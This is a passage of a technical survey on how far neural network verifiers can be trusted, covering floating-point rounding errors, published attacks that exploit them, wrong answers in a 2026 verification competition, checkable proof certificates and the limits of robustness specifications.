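| Method | Affine, correct | Affine, planted error | Max pooling, correct | Max pooling, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 541 | 184 | 4 | 0.3 |
| DeepZ | 855 | 833 | 365 | 1,781 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 890 | 10 | 197 | 1,396 |

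Most simpler operations, such as ReLU or the addition of two neurons, took less than three seconds. A developer spends this time once per transformer, not on every query, so it does not slow down the verifier, and even half an hour is reasonable.

Planted errors may be easier to find than the mistakes experts make, and the tests do not measure how often published methods contain errors. ProveSound can't yet check transformers for sigmoid and tanh, or joint relaxations of several neurons. It checks the written specification using real numbers, so a separate implementation could still contain programming or rounding errors. A transformer can also pass the check but give bounds too loose to prove anything.

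### Separating constraints from solvers in ACT

ACT generates constraints and solves them in separate steps. Ladner and colleagues report that both steps belong to its back end, while a front end translates networks and specifications into a common internal format. The commercial solver Gurobi is optional, and in principle a developer could replace the solver without rewriting the rules that generate the constraints. The new solver would still have to handle those constraints quickly enough for branch and bound.

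ACT also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the neurons' values lie within the computed bounds. This check doesn't require knowing how the verifier computed the bounds, so it can expose errors in any component, but only if a sample happens to reveal them. If a bug gave x7 an upper bound of 1.99, only about one random input in 400 would push x7 above it.

We can't infer much about the disadvantages of separating the components from ACT's tenth place in the 2026 competition, because ACT entered only 14 benchmarks and nobody tested a version with the components combined. Nobody has measured the advantages of separating them either.

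### Joining two proofs

Some verifiers can produce a proof that an independent program checks, but Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the existing ones do not support network abstraction. A proof about a small network is not enough, since a bug in the merging program could have produced a network that does not cover the original. They therefore propose an *abstract proof* with two parts:

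- a proof that the small network meets the specification
- a proof that, if the small network meets the specification, the original does too.

Together, the two parts of the proof imply that the original network meets the specification. The plan is to use Marabou for the first part and CORA, another verifier from the competition, to build the small network. CORA removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to cover anything they could have contributed. In Query B, x5 and x6 both range from 0 to 2, so removing them turns x7 into the interval from 0 to 4. The second part of the proof has to show that such intervals are wide enough.

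The small network now produces a range of outputs for each input, so it is no longer a standard network, and someone has to translate the query before Marabou can read it. The merging rule gave a worse bound of 8 for Query B, but it produced a standard network that needed no translation.

The proposed algorithm produces proofs only after a verifier has shown that the small network meets the specification. The earlier rounds can therefore use any verifier, even one that can't produce proofs. If either part of the proof fails, the algorithm refines the network and tries again.

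Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect the combined proofs to be smaller than proofs about the original network, because a smaller network should need fewer case splits. They describe the work as preliminary and leave the experiments for later, so nobody yet knows whether this reduction outweighs what the second part of the proof adds. The second part also depends on how the abstraction works. A proof that CORA's intervals are wide enough does not justify taking the maximum of two weights, so each new way of shrinking a network needs its own proof rule.

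## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A "proved" answer can mislead in three ways. The verifier may have a bug and accept a false property. The proof may hold for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that runs it, because the program rounds its numbers. Or the property may be true but leave out what people care about. Proofs about the abstraction and automatic checks of its transformers help only with the first problem.

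### Rounding

Most machine learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, but the computer has to round 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. The order of addition can therefore change a result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Rounding can break even a property with a comfortable margin. In the example network, x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 is always at least 1 more than x12 = x10, which proves Query A. Suppose someone replaces the 1 with 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will still prove the property, because the two expressions are mathematically equal. But when both pixels are 0, a program that adds the terms from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0 for both outputs, so x11 is not greater than x12.

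Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But the errors are hard to predict because programs add numbers in different orders, and some fast methods for convolution reorganise the whole calculation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that formats such as ONNX do not specify these details.

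A verifier can allow for rounding errors by widening its bounds slightly, as DeepPoly does. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on a CPU, but not on a GPU. The wider bounds cover only the ways of calculating that the verifier's developers anticipated, so a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly could still miss a fault that appears only on a particular device. Someone who knows how that device adds numbers could plant such a fault.

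### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that break properties a verifier has "proved". They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Their attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
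2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to switching labels.
3. Repeatedly add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, without leaving the allowed region, and keep those that bring the label closer to switching.

The changes in step 3 barely affect the exact output, but they alter the rounding errors unpredictably. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset with five programs for computing convolutions and found a wrong label in 82 of the 320 cases.

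| Program for convolutions | MNIST failures (of 32) | CIFAR-10 failures (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is fast but has larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its cases. These results show that someone who can choose the images can find failures on purpose. Because the attack chose images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, the results do not mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong.

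Loose bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN's bounds overestimate how much a network's output can change, so it can only prove properties that hold with some margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones.

That protection fails if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two outputs, a constant 0.0000001 and a neuron u whose exact value is always 0 in the chosen region. CROWN proved that u never becomes active, so the constant is always the larger output. In practice, rounding pushed u above the constant and changed the label on all five programs. The gap between the outputs looks suspiciously small, but an attacker can hide this by adding layers that multiply the outputs by 10 million.

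Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed networks to exploit rounding. The verifier miscalculated these networks' robustness. This attack exploited errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, whereas Jia and Rinard's second attack exploited differences between CROWN's calculations and those of the program that runs the network.

A tempting solution is to prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They consider three other approaches:

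- The verifier could calculate with exact fractions. This would probably be slow, and the proof would apply only to a program that also runs the network exactly.
- The verifier could round every bound outwards. This is more practical, but the proof depends on how the program carries out the calculation, so the verifier's developers should state which programs it covers.
- The network could use only values from a coarse grid. If the grid spacing is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest grid point removes the error completely. Researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks less than those of ordinary ones.

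### Verifying the program itself

Manino and colleagues tested whether general software verifiers can analyse the program that runs a network, including its rounding. One example is SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A verifier that works with real numbers would prove that the output never falls, even though it does in the program.

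One benchmark of neural network code contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers are known in advance, some by construction and others from exhaustive tests. On average, the eight verifiers tested gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

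Functions such as tanh add difficulty because they come from a mathematical library whose exact results vary between systems. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions helped only slightly. Most of the tools had improved greatly after an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023, so the low scores may partly reflect how little attention developers had paid to such programs. For now, tools that model rounding precisely cannot handle the networks that specialised verifiers can.

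### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report 1,135 penalties in the competition's regular track. The table shows where they occurred.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware classifiers (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
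| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | dist-shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. They include Vibecheck, whose code an AI wrote.

A tool gets a penalty for calling a false property "proved" or for reporting a violation with an invalid or missing counterexample. The published penalty counts combine these errors, although only a false proof makes a verifier unsound in the sense used here. At least some of Agate's penalties came from a last-minute bug, since fixed by its developer, in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples but credited it with 254 proofs.

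The penalties strongly affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP queries but scored zero on that benchmark, because each penalty cancels 15 correct answers. If it had answered "unknown" on the 94 queries where it was penalised, it would have scored about 1,866 points overall and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

The absence of penalties is limited evidence that a verifier's answers are correct, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and accept "proved" unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct. On cGAN, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

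### Checking counterexamples

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but rounding can make the result ambiguous. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small amount. This tolerance changed the problem being solved, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

Suppose the property is that x7 in the example network never exceeds 2.00005. The property is true because the maximum value of x7 is 2. If the rules allowed inputs to be 0.0001 too large, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0. This gives x7 = 2.0002, which looks like a violation.

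In 2026, the organisers required inputs to meet the specification exactly. They ignored the outputs that tools submitted and ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. There were three possible results:

| Input | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Breaks the property exactly | Full points, and any tool that answered "proved" gets a penalty |
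| Allowed | Within 0.0001 of breaking the property | Full points, but no penalty for tools that answered "proved" |
| Not allowed, or allowed with an output further away | – | Penalty |

The input x1 = 1.0001 is now invalid, but x1 = 1 is allowed and gives x7 = 2, which is only 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that submitted x1 = 1 as a counterexample would get full points, and so would a tool that correctly proved the property. The tolerance prevents tools from losing points over small numerical differences, but it also means that a wrong answer sometimes earns points.

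Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds its results. Using a fixed version makes the decision repeatable, but another program might give a different answer for an input very close to the limit.

### Benchmarks with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark makes it possible to check a verifier's answers without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample. Edoardo Manino built it from 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. A translation like the one in the NP-completeness proof turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer, so the right answer to every query is known.

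Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 queries. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other properties, which is a failure of completeness, not soundness. SuperSimple's 14 penalties are more worrying because it uses the same library for its bounds as alpha-beta-CROWN. The published totals do not show whether the penalties came from errors in its bounds or its counterexamples. The queries leave little room for numerical error because one of the outputs must be 0 or less, which happens only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

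In 2026, SoundnessBench had 60 queries, only some of which contained a planted counterexample. SuperSimple's standard attack found no violations, while Vibecheck found 39 and alpha-beta-CROWN found 45. Alpha-beta-CROWN also received its only penalty of the competition on this benchmark.

Five tools each got credit for proving 14 properties in SoundnessBench. Shared errors are unlikely but possible, since several of these tools use similar bounding methods. The organisers had not yet begun to score such benchmarks against the known answers, though they planned to explore this. Without such scoring, a tool can earn points for "proving" a property with a planted violation if every other tool misses the violation.

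Both benchmarks use simple, synthetic problems. A tool could pass them and still have a bug in, say, its bounds for attention layers, which neither benchmark contains.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can provide stronger evidence by writing a proof for a separate program to check. The checker does not have to find the proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and easier to get right. A version of Marabou produces each such proof as a tree that follows its case splits.

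At each leaf of the tree, the verifier has shown that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that such a set has a simple certificate, which assigns a non-negative multiplier to each inequality so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction.

Take the case of Query B where the first two ReLUs are both active. A counterexample needs 2·x1 ≥ 2.5, but x1 can be at most 1. With both inequalities pointing the same way, these conditions are

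−2·x1 ≤ −2.5 and x1 ≤ 1.

The multipliers are 1 and 2. The checker only has to double the second inequality and add it to the first, which gives 0 ≤ −0.5, an impossibility.

The tree for Query B had three leaves, so the full proof needs three certificates:

| Leaf | What a counterexample needs | Multipliers for the input limits | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 ≥ 2.5 | 0.5 for x1 ≤ 1 and 0.5 for −x2 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |
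| x3 active, x4 active | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | 2 for x1 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |
| x3 active, x4 inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | 1 for x1 ≤ 1 and 1 for x2 ≤ 1 | 2 ≥ 2.5 |

The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover every combination of ReLU states. For the first leaf, it must check that x4 stays between −2 and 2, because the leaf uses the chord for x6, which is valid only in that range. A complete proof must therefore justify the intermediate ranges that the verifier computed.

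Certificates also reduce the danger of rounding errors in the verifier. Suppose it returns the multiplier 1.999 in place of 2. The inequalities then add up to

−0.001·x1 ≤ −0.501.

This is still impossible because x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least −0.001. A checker that uses exact fractions can confirm this. If the error were large enough to matter, the checker would reject the certificate.

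The main drawback of producing proofs is the memory and time it takes. Elboher, Isac and colleagues explain that proofs tend to be large and use a lot of the verifier's memory. A proof tree has one more leaf than it has splits, and Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for the first aircraft property alone. Some of a verifier's optimisations also have no matching proof rule, so developers have to turn them off, which slows the search.

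Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "proved" answers as a long-term goal for the competition. Checking these proofs would expose unsound answers such as SobolBox's, even when no other tool could find a counterexample. A proof based on real-number arithmetic would still not cover rounding in the program that runs the network. Checking the proof would also not reveal mistakes in translating the original requirement into a query.

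### What the specification leaves out

Local robustness is the most common property in these benchmarks, and it covers only a small region around each chosen image. A new handwritten 7 will almost never match a test image to within 0.1 at all 784 pixels, so proofs for thousands of test images provide no direct guarantee for the next digit someone writes. Shifting a test digit by one pixel can also take it outside the region, since pixels at the edge of a stroke may change from black to white.

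Robustness does not imply that the label is correct. Jia and Rinard define robustness as keeping the label the network gives to the original image. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the region. Studies usually avoid this by leaving out misclassified images.

Even a property about realistic changes can cover very little. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when a robot's camera moves. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the benchmark's designers give 0.01 millimetres as an example of the range of movement. A proof for that range covers 0.02 millimetres, counting both directions, so covering ten centimetres along one line would take about 5,000 proofs.

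The safeNLP benchmark has a different problem, because its specifications describe the encodings of sentences rather than the meanings its users care about. Each specification covers a box around the encodings of one sentence's paraphrases. Suppose an encoding had only two numbers, and two paraphrases were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), and one of these might encode a sentence with a different meaning. If one did, a proof for the whole box would guarantee that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

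The benchmark's boxes also surround only sentences from the positive class, such as those that ask whether the user is talking to a robot. A classifier that answered "positive" to everything would satisfy all 1,080 specifications but would be useless as a filter. An ordinary accuracy test on negative sentences would reveal the fault.
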